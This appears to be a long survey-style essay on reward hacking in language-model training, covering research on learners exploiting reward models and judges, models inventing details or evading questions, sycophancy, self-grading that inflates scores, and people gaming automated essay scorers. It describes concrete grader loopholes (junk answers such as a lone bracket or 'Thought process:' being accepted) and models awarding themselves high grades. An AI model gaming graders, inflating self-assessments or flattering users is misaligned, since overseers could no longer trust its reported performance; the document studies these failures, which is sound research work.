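In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what a learner's unearned reward consists of. Rent-seeking is an economics term for gaining wealth without producing anything of value, for example by lobbying a regulator. An answer's "rent" is its score minus its gold reward, both measured in standard deviations of the same reference group.

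The learners and reward models were open models from three families, Qwen, Llama and OLMo, with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The reward models all learned from the same pool of comparisons, to which each family contributed equally. For reinforcement learning, the researchers chose a Qwen and a Llama reward model that were equally accurate, each picking the better answer in 79.8% of test pairs. They trained a Qwen learner and a Llama learner against each reward model, running each combination three times for 600 steps. The gold reward was the average score from two larger reward models, and separate language-model judges agreed with it on about 86% of pairs.

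To measure how much of the improvement was unearned, they used the capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in score)

If the score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, meaning that the gold reward doesn't match 40% of the score gain. An index of 0 means that it matches the whole gain, and an index above 1 means that quality fell. The index is unstable when the score has barely changed, so the researchers calculated it only for score gains of at least 0.25.

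In the runs without audits, the index ended between 0.41 and 0.66. The gold reward levelled off but did not collapse, which the researchers attribute to the KL divergence penalty. In one run the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, because the score kept climbing after the gold reward had stopped. The Llama learners ended with higher indices than the Qwen learners, but they had also moved further from their starting models, so the two groups were not compared at the same amount of steering.

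The researchers then removed one behaviour at a time from the finished answers and rescored them. If turning an answer's headings and bullet points into plain text lowers its score a lot but its gold reward only a little, the formatting had raised the score without a matching gain in quality. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unearned gain for the Qwen learner with the Qwen reward model, and 8% for the Llama learner with the same reward model. With the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4% for either learner, and lists of outside resources accounted for about 5%.

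Best-of-n selection from the starting models produced no unearned reward from formatting, so the Qwen learner's formatting habit came from training. Formatting also became more common in larger public models. In three series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed level in a last stage that used checked answers instead of a reward model.

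Longer answers were associated with 14% to 30% of the unearned gain. In the most extreme case, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The percentage estimate comes from comparing answers of different lengths to the same prompt, so it shows a correlation and overlaps with the estimate for formatting. Together, length and the eight behaviours that the researchers could remove explain at most about half of the unearned gain.

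### Invention and evasion

Part of the rest concerns what the answers claim. Wang, Du and colleagues asked the models about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. An honest answer is that the model can't verify the item. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions. The table shows percentages of answers, averaged over three runs for the trained models.

| Learner | Reward model | Capture index | Invents details | Doesn't answer real question | Answers it correctly |
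|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before training | – | 83 | 10 | 41 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 97 | 10 | 35 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 17 | 67 | 21 |
| Llama | before training | – | 95 | 21 | 35 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 30 | 98 | 2 |

Training with the Qwen reward model made both learners invent details almost every time, though they already did so most of the time before training. On the starting models' answers, this reward model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model favoured signs of diligence, such as advice on how to look something up. Learners trained with it invented much less, but they also stopped answering real questions. The Llama learner got 2% of them right, down from 35%. It had learned a way of answering that scored well on almost any question, rather than becoming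 more honest in any useful sense.

Although the two reward models were equally accurate and neither could check facts, they changed the same learner in opposite directions. The training prompts rarely concerned things that don't exist, so the learners must have carried these habits over from ordinary questions.

One result fits the explanation less well. On the Llama learner's starting answers, even the Llama reward model scored answers with invented details about 0.56 standard deviations higher than honest admissions of uncertainty, yet training cut the learner's rate of invention from 95% to 30%. The comparison covers only these two kinds of answer, and answers that evaded the question but gave practical advice may have scored higher than both. To predict what a learner will do, a developer has to compare a behaviour with all its likely alternatives.

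A grader that can check facts may also encourage a model to make them up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with students who bluff in exams. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance does. Most public benchmarks score answers this way.

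Kalai and colleagues also argue that some invention comes from inability, since a model can't infer a stranger's birthday from a general pattern. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that their analysis does not separate inability from incentive by experiment. The Qwen learner started with the same knowledge under both reward models, so the difference between 97% and 17% must come from the scores it received.

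### Sycophancy that training left alone

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is wrong. Wang, Du and colleagues measured it by adding a hint to the factual questions, in which the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Before any training with a reward model, the hint raised the share of wrong answers by 57 percentage points for the Qwen learner and 64 for the Llama learner, counting only responses that gave either the right answer or the suggested one.

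The reward models did not penalize this. Answers that followed the wrong hint scored about the same as answers that didn't, though their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The reward models therefore greatly overrated sycophantic answers. But after 600 steps, the hint's effect was still within 9 points of its starting value for every combination of learner and reward model. (The figure for the Llama learner with the Llama reward model is very uncertain, because that learner hardly answered anything.) Sycophancy stayed near its old level because the reward models gave agreement with the hint neither a penalty nor a bonus.

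Sycophancy can grow when the evaluator does favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues wrote questions that contained a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with public reward models. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n selection made the chosen answers to those questions more sycophantic and the answers to the others less so. An average over many questions could hide these opposite effects, which is one reason to be careful with the flat result above.

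An April 2025 update to ChatGPT may be an example, from ordinary use, of a model learning to exploit an evaluator's errors. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more eager to please, to the point of validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal. People may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. But this is the company's own account, and OpenAI had changed several things at once.

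### Evaluators from the learner's own family

Language-model judges often favour text from their own model family. Wang, Du and colleagues found this bias in reward models, which scored answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high before selection or training. They did not find that learners exploited related evaluators more than unrelated ones. After reinforcement learning to the same KL divergence, the capture index differed by 0.002 between related and unrelated pairs (95% interval −0.100 to 0.101).

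A bonus that applies equally to all of a learner's answers doesn't change which of them score highest. But the bonus does matter when an evaluator compares different models, because the evaluator will rank models related to it slightly too high.

The amount of training data mattered far more than model family. When the researchers selected the best of 64 answers, the average capture index fell from 0.42 with reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.17 with those trained on 80,000. All the reward models in this experiment learned from the same data, so a learner might still gain an advantage or a disadvantage if a developer trains the reward model mostly on answers from the learner's own family.

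### Predicting the first flaw a learner will exploit

Some judges have flaws so crude that anyone can list them in advance. When a judge compares a model's answer to a maths problem with the correct one, it may accept a lone opening bracket, or just the words "Thought process:". Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of these flaws a learner would exploit first. They tested 14 kinds of worthless answer against seven judges and made a prediction for each run before training. They call the predictor exposure:

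exposure = rate at which the learner produces the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for it

The invented example below has three patterns. Each training step in the study used 256 answers, so the expected number of accepted junk answers per step is the exposure times 256.

| Pattern | Learner produces it | Judge accepts it | Accepted per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90% | 2.3 |
| B | 4% | 50% | 5.1 |
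| C | 5% | 10% | 1.3 |

Of the three patterns, A fools the judge most easily and C is the one the learner produces most often, but B leads to accepted answers at the fastest rate. If a pattern needs about 400 accepted answers to take hold, B takes hold after 78 steps, A after 174 and C only after more than 300. These estimates are too long because a pattern becomes more common as training reinforces it, but their order is usually right. In the real runs, patterns took hold after between 234 and 804 accepted answers.

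The learner exploited the evaluator in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in six, and the highest production rate in two. In five runs, that pattern led on neither factor, like B. The 12 runs started from only three versions of the learner, so they are not fully independent. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more from new starting versions, each with two patterns chosen so that the one with higher exposure was lower on one of the two factors. In all six, the learner first exploited the pattern with higher exposure.

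The false-positive rate is a better guide to whether a learner will exploit a pattern at all. Between a pattern that a learner exploited and one that it didn't, the exploited pattern has the higher false-positive rate about 94% of the time and the higher exposure about 97% of the time. A developer who knows only the judge's weaknesses can therefore make a useful list of risks, and knowing the learner's habits helps to rank them.

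Exposure does not predict what happens once most answers contain the first pattern. Another pattern can then replace it if the judge accepts the new one even more often and the learner still produces it. Fixing one flaw may not help much. In two runs the researchers rejected the winning pattern by rule, and another took over only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

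### Why hard questions matter

The learner exploited the judge in 12 of the 21 runs that combined hard problems with planted flaws, and in none of the 12 that used easy problems. The training method, GRPO, explains much of this difference. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share q, an accepted answer gets the weight

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the judges that were easy to fool accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems, which gives a weight of about 1.9, and about 65% on easy problems, which gives a weight of about 0.7. A junk answer accepted on a hard problem is often the only accepted answer in its group, so training reinforces it strongly, whereas on an easy problem it competes with several correct solutions.

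Problem difficulty can also determine whether a pattern becomes more or less common. Pattern B, which the judge accepts half the time, does better than the average answer when the judge accepts 20% of answers overall, but worse when it accepts 65%. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for the average acceptance rate, the adjusted measure separated exploited patterns from the rest 99% of the time. The hard and easy problems also came from partly different collections, which might explain some of the gap between them. Leaving out hard problems would be an awkward remedy in any case, because a model has little left to learn from easy ones.

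### Why the researchers had to plant the flaws

Lyu and colleagues found only 19 cases of the junk patterns in 174,760 ordinary answers from the learner. Even if the judge had accepted all of them, the learner would have received about 0.03 rewards per step, roughly 70 times too few for the exploitation they observed. They therefore first trained the learner on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with junk. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of these examples, and they rotated the amounts so that every pattern had each amount once. Learners without planted junk never exploited the judge within 300 steps.

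The experiment shows what a learner does with a flaw it already tends to trigger, but not how often that happens in ordinary training. Junk made up a large share of the examples in the main runs, about a quarter. In the six additional runs it made up 3% to 3.8%, and exposure still predicted the winner. All the runs used one learner with 1.5 billion parameters and a fixed set of patterns, and a more capable model might find flaws that nobody had listed.

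A model may learn to exploit a subtler flaw sooner when the feature that the flaw rewards also appears in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a judge that gave a bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and tested eight combinations of feature and task. In two of them the model never exploited the bonus, and the researchers suspect this was because it produced the feature too rarely. In the other six, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It began by step 116 in the three cases where good answers contained the feature about as often as bad ones, and only after step 450 in the two where the feature appeared mostly in bad answers. In those two cases, training that improved the answers would also have suppressed the feature. Six cases are too few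 to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the earlier example of answer length.

### Coaching as a search for flaws

Teachers who coach for a test also exploit some of its weaknesses and ignore others. A trick raises a class's score in proportion to how often pupils use it and how often it earns a mark, so predictable questions make coaching more worthwhile. Jennings and Bearak's results on frequently tested standards are consistent with this, but such data can't show what pupils would have learned from the same teacher under a different test.

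Researchers can train two identical copies of an AI model, changing only the evaluator, and see one become inventive and the other evasive. They can also set how common a bad habit is before training, or remove a single habit from a finished answer and measure how the score changes. Koretz and colleagues could measure the gap between two maths tests, but not how much each classroom practice contributed to it.

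The small models in these experiments differed from the teacher in an important way, because they could exploit only what they already happened to produce. A teacher can study old exam papers or buy a preparation book, and a class that has never used Pythagorean triples can start using them the next morning. If a model could work out how its answers would be scored, it would be much like the teacher, and its earlier answers would be a poor guide to which flaw it would exploit first.

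## When the evaluator changes along with the learner

Developers who can't list an evaluator's flaws before training can try to correct them as they appear by retraining the evaluator on the learner's latest answers. The learner then adapts to the updated evaluator, so each update relies on answers that the previous one helped to produce. This loop can settle on a good evaluator or a bad one, or never settle.

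### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. If the bank refits its model to the new defaults, it will charge different rates, which will change the defaults it uses for the next refit.

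An evaluator can be in the same position. Suppose it marks reports partly by comparing their length with θ, the number of pages it treats as normal. Learners would write one page if left alone, but they add ε pages for every page in θ:

average length = 1 + εθ

After each round, the developers reset θ to the average length of the latest reports. The table shows what happens if θ starts at 0.

| Round | θ when ε = 0.5 | θ when ε = 1.2 |
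|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 |

When ε is 0.5, the distance between θ and 2 halves every round. When θ is 2, learners write 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 pages, so resetting θ doesn't change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because the evaluator is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. When ε is 1.2, each increase is 20% larger than the last, and the reports grow without limit.

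Let ε be the most the data can shift when the evaluator changes by one unit. By the general theorem, retraining converges on a single stable point if ε is less than γ/β, where γ is the least curvature of the error formula and β limits how fast its slope can change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the threshold is 1, as in the page example. Above the threshold, retraining can fail to converge.

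The process can also cycle without settling. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 if the evaluator predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, so an evaluator that refits to each outcome alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. A similar cycle could occur if developers removed the check for a trick as soon as learners stopped using the trick, and learners then started using it again.

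### Good predictions, bad teaching

At the stable point, the evaluator expects two pages and the average learner writes two. But suppose one page is best for readers. Every report is then about twice as long as it should be, and the evaluator's prediction error doesn't show this. If the developers had left θ at 0, learners would have written the ideal single page, even though the evaluator's prediction would have been wrong by a page.

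Perdomo and colleagues also define a performatively optimal point, where prediction error is lowest once the evaluator's effect on the data is included. In the page example, this is the same as the stable point, provided the spread of lengths doesn't change. The two points differ when a prediction also affects how predictable the outcome is. Suppose a forecaster announces that a coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the announcement changes the true probability to 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. This forecast overstates the chance of heads, but it makes the coin more predictable, and the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

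The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that an optimal evaluator need not be the best fit to the data that result from using it, so ordinary retraining can move away from it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie close together if the data respond only weakly to the evaluator and the error formula meets certain conditions. If the formula doesn't meet them, the difference can be very large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes one case in which the stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and another in which retraining converges on the point with the highest error.

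Even the optimal point is optimal only for prediction. The calculation leaves out the readers' preference for one page, because the developers reset θ to match what learners were doing and never asked anyone whether it was good. In preference training, by contrast, developers normally ask for new judgements of the learner's answers.

### Fresh judgements after every round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this kind of updating with small open models. The learner had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. In each of four rounds, the latest learner answered 1,000 instructions, and the gold model compared pairs of its answers. The researchers trained a new reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train the learner for 6,000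 steps.

The gap between score and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as each round restarted from the original learner. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

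Part of this gain could come from having more data, because pooling the comparisons from all four rounds gave the best results. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first-round model, which was trained on the same number, so judgements of the learner's current answers helped even without more data. Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds was not clearly better than using the newest model alone.

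The updated reward models were much less successful at repairing a learner that had already gone wrong. When the researchers continued from the previous round's learner instead of starting again, it overoptimized in the second round and did not recover. By then its answers had lost much of their variety, so training had few better answers to reinforce. Mixing the parameters of the old and new learners helped on average but did not fix the worst cases.

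In this experiment the same gold model supplied the corrections and measured their success. Four rounds brought the small reward models closer to the gold model but could not correct the gold model's own mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar problem with human approval, which developers often use both to train reward models and to test the results, so that failures in training and testing are correlated.

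### What the evaluator learns from an expert

Human experts can write more than "A is better than B". In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether a judge could learn from detailed criticism. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In each case the judge started as the same model as the learner.

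Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but took on the order of 100,000 expert reviews. The table shows how much of that gain other methods achieved with fewer reviews.

| Judge | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, stopped near its best | 8% | 39% |
| Revised scoring instructions | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Retrained on expert reviews, smaller sample | around 80% | 100% |
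| Retrained on expert reviews, larger sample | 100% | 100% |

Ye and Benton trained the learner until the expert's scores began to fall, then paused training to collect new reviews and rewrite the judge's instructions. For stories, this took around 3,000 reviews in total, many of which served only to detect the fall. Almost all the improvement came before or just after the first revision. Later instructions still agreed somewhat with the expert on the learner's new answers, but they too soon became unreliable as the learner changed.

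Retraining the judge's parameters worked better. These runs collected new reviews after a fixed number of steps instead of waiting for a fall. The smallest version for stories used 3,000 reviews at the start and 1,500 at each update. The expert's written criticism mattered a great deal. A judge trained only on the expert's scores had as much data as the largest version, and each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the learner overoptimized against it within 200 steps every time. A score alone shows that a story is weak but not why, so the judge can infer the wrong reason, and the learner can then exploit that error.

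Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model that could review thousands of stories. A human editor might give better criticism but would certainly give less of it.

### Revising the evaluator during training

Waiting for a learner to overoptimize is risky if the damage is hard to undo, so some methods revise the evaluator continually. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write and to play characters in conversations. Every five training steps, an AI agent checked recent answers and their scores for faults in the scoring and proposed changes. It could alter the criteria, replace a graded score with a checklist or a penalty, or change how scores were combined. The system tried each proposal on the same set of recent answers and kept the current evaluator unless a proposal corrected the fault without spoiling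 scores that were already right.

Before training, the model's average roleplay score from three strong judges was 60.9. Training with fixed or partly adaptive criteria lowered it slightly, to between 58.6 and 60.0, while the full method raised it to 65.7. Writing scores differed much less. They rose from 54.9 to 57.0 with the full method and to between 56.2 and 56.5 with the others. Li and colleagues had also defined certain patterns in advance as exploitation. In writing, their full method reduced these from 7.7% to 6.5%, while fixed criteria roughly doubled them. The agent never saw the list of patterns, so it couldn't have aimed at them directly.

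A new run that used the finished evaluator from the beginning reached a roleplay score of only 60.6. The evaluator had evolved to distinguish between the answers of a partly trained learner, and was perhaps poorly suited to a beginner's. Similarly, a mark scheme that separates good essays from excellent ones may be little help to a class that can't yet write a paragraph.

The method needed no new human judgements, but it did need an agent able to recognise bad scoring and a judge almost seven times the learner's size. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) instead uses correct answers to limit what the evaluator can learn from the learner's work. Its reward model scores the evidence that a learner gathers from a long document, and updates only on examples where those scores agree with whether the learner's answer was correct.

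### Retraining without new judgements

If developers could keep a reward model accurate by retraining it on its own scores, they would need no experts or answer keys. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of retraining in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. After each training step, they took the answers that the reward model had scored highest and lowest for each prompt, treated the higher-scoring one as better, and used the pair to update the model's final scoring layer. An answer that scored highest because of some flaw would therefore be treated as a good example.

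In conversation, retraining the reward model alone raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama learner's win rate on a public benchmark only slightly, from 30.2% with a fixed reward model to 31.8%. In summarisation, it lowered a smaller learner's win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%.

The full method, R2M, worked much better. It also learned from the reward model's own rankings, but it gave the reward model access to the learner's hidden states, which are the numbers the learner computes internally as it processes an answer. The same win rates rose to 38.2% and 81.6%, and the reward model's accuracy on unseen preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the benefit in conversation disappeared.

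This is the best evidence that an evaluator can improve during training without fresh labels. The added information probably came from what the learner had already learned about good and bad answers. Huang and colleagues found that two answers with the same preference label tended to produce more similar hidden states than two with different labels. But the results compare finished learners, so we can't tell from them how long the advantage would last under heavier training. If training made the hidden states of bad answers resemble those of good ones, the reward model could lose the signal that had helped it.

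### Models that grade themselves

A learner can also use its knowledge to grade its own work. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without using any correct answers. After each solution, they asked the current version of the same model, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

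Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as fast as when the researchers trained on correct answers. Some of this gain may have come from the model learning to format its answers correctly. Still, the self-grades were accurate enough to steer the model towards good solutions. Freezing the grader at the start made little difference, so the success didn't depend on the grader changing along with the learner.

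When training went on much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The learner filled its solutions with empty claims that logic allowed no other answer, or repeated the final answer many times. Adding three frozen models from other families to the grading panel made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the learner found phrases that most graders accepted.

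A few correct answers largely prevented it. When the grader was given the right answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed level, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few were enough. If a trick raises the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99%, the reward increases by about 0.1. If the grader has the right answer and gives a wrong one a 0.1% probability of "Yes", the reward is about −6.9. Even if this happens on only one problem in a hundred, the average penalty is about 0.07, almost as large as the gain from the trick.

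Agreement can replace an explicit grade if a model answers the same question many times and each answer earns a reward for matching the others. This works if the most common answer is usually right, but the model can also get a perfect score by always saying the same thing. In an experiment in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and ended up giving the same letter for most of them. If the right letters were evenly spread, always giving that letter would be right about 10% of the time. This outcome is stable, like the two-page reports, because the evaluator predicts the learner perfectly and has nothing left to correct. A bonus for varied answers could prevent the collapse, but some bonuses that worked on a fresh model were too weak to reverse a collapse that had already happened.

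*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports similar collapses for three self-rewarding methods on two collections of mathematics problems. Its main remedy is to reword each question and use the answers to one version to check the answers to the other. In a variant, a slowly updated copy of the learner supplies the provisional answers. These became more accurate during training, whereas those from a frozen copy hardly improved. Updating an evaluator can therefore help even when the learner is its only source of new knowledge. But rewording only adds the requirement that a right answer not depend on phrasing, which a model that answered "C" to everything would also meet.

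### When the grade itself earns the reward

Rentschler and Roberts rewarded the solution but not the "Yes", so the model could increase its reward only by writing solutions that it would accept. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) instead reinforced both the answer and the grade. Their models wrote an answer and then graded it between 0 and 1, and that grade was the reward. The best strategy is then to write 1 every time. Since the answer doesn't affect the reward, training doesn't push the model to improve it.

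When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained on its own grades for one-sentence news summaries, it soon gave itself about 0.95, while its measured quality was about 0.05. Its measured quality reached about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward instead. Africa and Ting also had the model grade itself without the grade affecting training, which let them separate ordinary overconfidence from the effect of the reward. The grade exceeded measured quality by 0.55 in that condition, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward.

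Much of the inflation was therefore present even without an incentive. Some of it may also come from measuring quality with ROUGE, a word-overlap score that can be quite low for a good summary worded differently from the reference. A model that fairly gave such a summary 0.7 would look overconfident. The extra 0.37 when the grade counted is more convincing evidence of inflation, although it comes from only two models, three tasks and short runs of 500 rounds. An easy reward didn't always stop the model from doing the work. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the problems right.

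### A judge that has seen the earlier drafts

A language model can start to score its own work more generously without any training. In self-refinement, a model writes a draft, criticises and scores it, revises it and repeats the process. Each new score depends on the conversation so far, so the evaluator can change between drafts even though its parameters stay fixed.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 personal essays for university applications. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 served as both author and judge for five rounds, with a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style. Three human readers scored each essay with the same rubric, without seeing the conversation or any other version of that essay.

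GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the readers' scores, which soon stopped improving and fell in the last round. The readers saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. When another copy of GPT-3.5 judged each essay in isolation, its scores stayed close to the readers'. The inflation therefore seems to have come from the shared conversation rather than from essays persuasive enough to fool any GPT-3.5 judge.

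The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. The judge's scores diverged clearly from the readers' when the author and judge saw the same number of rounds, even just one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and judge with the same context misread the rubric in the same way. With GPT-4, the inflation was milder and the readers' scores were rising by the end, so these results may overstate the problem for current models.

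A developer can correct this kind of drift without a better judge, because the same judge works well in a new conversation. Starting a new conversation would not have helped Rentschler and Roberts, whose grader saw each solution separately and still accepted the empty phrases.

### Evaluators that gain from high grades

Most of these evaluators gave wrong scores because they couldn't tell good work from bad. An evaluator that can tell the difference may still have a reason to be generous. *Strategic Evaluation: Subjects, Evaluators, and Society* (Laufer, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to American universities. In a study of 200 institutions, the share of A grades rose from 15% in 1960 to 43% in 2009. Better students or teaching could explain some of that rise, and the grades alone can't show how much. But the trend was stronger at private universities, even after accounting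 for selectivity.

Laufer and colleagues describe three parties with different interests. Students want high grades for their careers. Lecturers who give high grades tend to get better reviews from students, and universities benefit from successful graduates and grateful donors. Everybody else wants grades to show who has done excellent work. In the formal model, society and the university have different sets of performances that they consider worthy of a high grade. Grade inflation enlarges the university's set, and students and lecturers have little reason to object.

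A simple calculation shows why such grades can keep rising. Suppose a university adds b points to every grade. It gains s for each point, but pays a reputational cost of (c/2)(b − m)², where m is the average number of points that universities added last year. Its best choice is

b = m + s/c

If every university reasons this way, grades rise by s/c every year. With s/c at 0.02 points, they rise by one point in fifty years, although no university is ever much more generous than the others. This is the page example with ε equal to 1, where the standard follows the learners' average and never settles. It also fits Laufer and colleagues' observation that a university may be afraid to lower its grades alone, because its students would look worse than students elsewhere.

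Better information about the students would not slow this down, because their true quality doesn't appear in the formula. A reward model has no donors, but the company that owns it may gain from flattering scores, for example by using them to advertise its own product. More training data will not correct a bias that the company has reason to keep. A fixed standard would stop the rise in this example. If the damage to reputation depended on the distance from honest grading instead of last year's average, each university would add s/c points once, leaving its grades too high but no longer rising.

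## People taught and graded by models

A model that scores work can steer people directly or through an AI tutor. An essay scorer grades a person's own writing and comments on it, and the person may learn to raise the score without learning to write. A scoring model can also be used to train an AI tutor. The tutor may learn to teach in whatever way scores well, and its pupils are then taught that way without ever seeing the scores.

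### What essay scorers reward

Automated essay scoring began in the 1960s, when the American psychologist Ellis Page built a program called Project Essay Grade. Computers couldn't judge an argument, so the program counted things that tend to go with good writing, such as essay length, word length and the number of commas. Page called the real qualities of an essay "trins" and their countable stand-ins "proxes". The program weighted the proxes to match human markers' grades as closely as possible. A pupil who knew that length counted could raise the score by padding the essay.

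Later scorers used more sophisticated features but had similar weaknesses. For *Stumping e-rater* (2002), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writing experts to fool e-rater, an essay scorer from the company behind the American graduate admission test. The experts found it easier to get marks that were too high than too low. In 2014 Les Perelman, who had run a writing programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with students to build a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical but meaningless essays. Commercial scorers gave these essays high marks.

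Children find these flaws too, not just adults who look for them on purpose. *These students figured out their tests were graded by AI* (The Verge, 2020) describes a boy whose online learning platform graded his short history answers within a second of submission. He started writing a couple of proper sentences followed by a string of likely keywords, and got full marks.

Language models are much better than Page's program at judging what a text means. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 9 billion parameters on a standard collection of 12,978 American school essays. The model's agreement with human markers was 0.803, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the pupils hadn't written those essays for this scorer, so the figure doesn't show how well it would grade a class that was trying to exploit it. In the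 earlier experiments with reasoning judges, agreement on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted what happened once a learner trained against the judge.

### People adapt before they see a score

Unlike the small AI models in earlier experiments, people can guess what an evaluator will reward as soon as they hear what kind of evaluator it is, and can act on that guess.

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for jobs or college places. In one study, people rated how analytically they approach tasks, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. Participants adjusted their answers for both kinds of assessor, but more than twice as far for an AI.

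In another study, with real consequences for participants, people ranked eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, to qualify for a research pool. They ranked the analytical ones slightly higher when an algorithm was evaluating them than when a person was. When an AI made the first selection and a human made the final decision, the effect shrank but didn't disappear.

The likely cause is a belief that AI gives the most weight to analytical ability. In one experiment, Goergen and colleagues told some participants that this belief was wrong and asked them to write down why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotion and intuition. Those participants then presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people who expected a human assessor. The participants in these studies had not learned from experience that an AI rewards analytical answers. They were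 adapting to a scoring rule that might not exist, so changing their answers could make the measure less accurate without raising their scores.

Expecting an AI assessor could still affect who gets a job. If an employer had accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have passed when they expected an AI to assess them but not when they expected a human. Some of them might have crossed that cutoff on any second attempt, because people rarely answer the same way twice, so the expected assessor probably doesn't account for all 27%.

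People can easily describe themselves differently. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, studied paid work instead. They asked 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs, and told about half that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. A caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned an extra dollar. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption.

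| | Expected a human grader | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Seconds per caption | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's grade, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Students' grade, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Workers who thought they were writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions in less time and pasted text about twice as often. ChatGPT gave these workers lower grades, while the graduate students gave them slightly higher ones.

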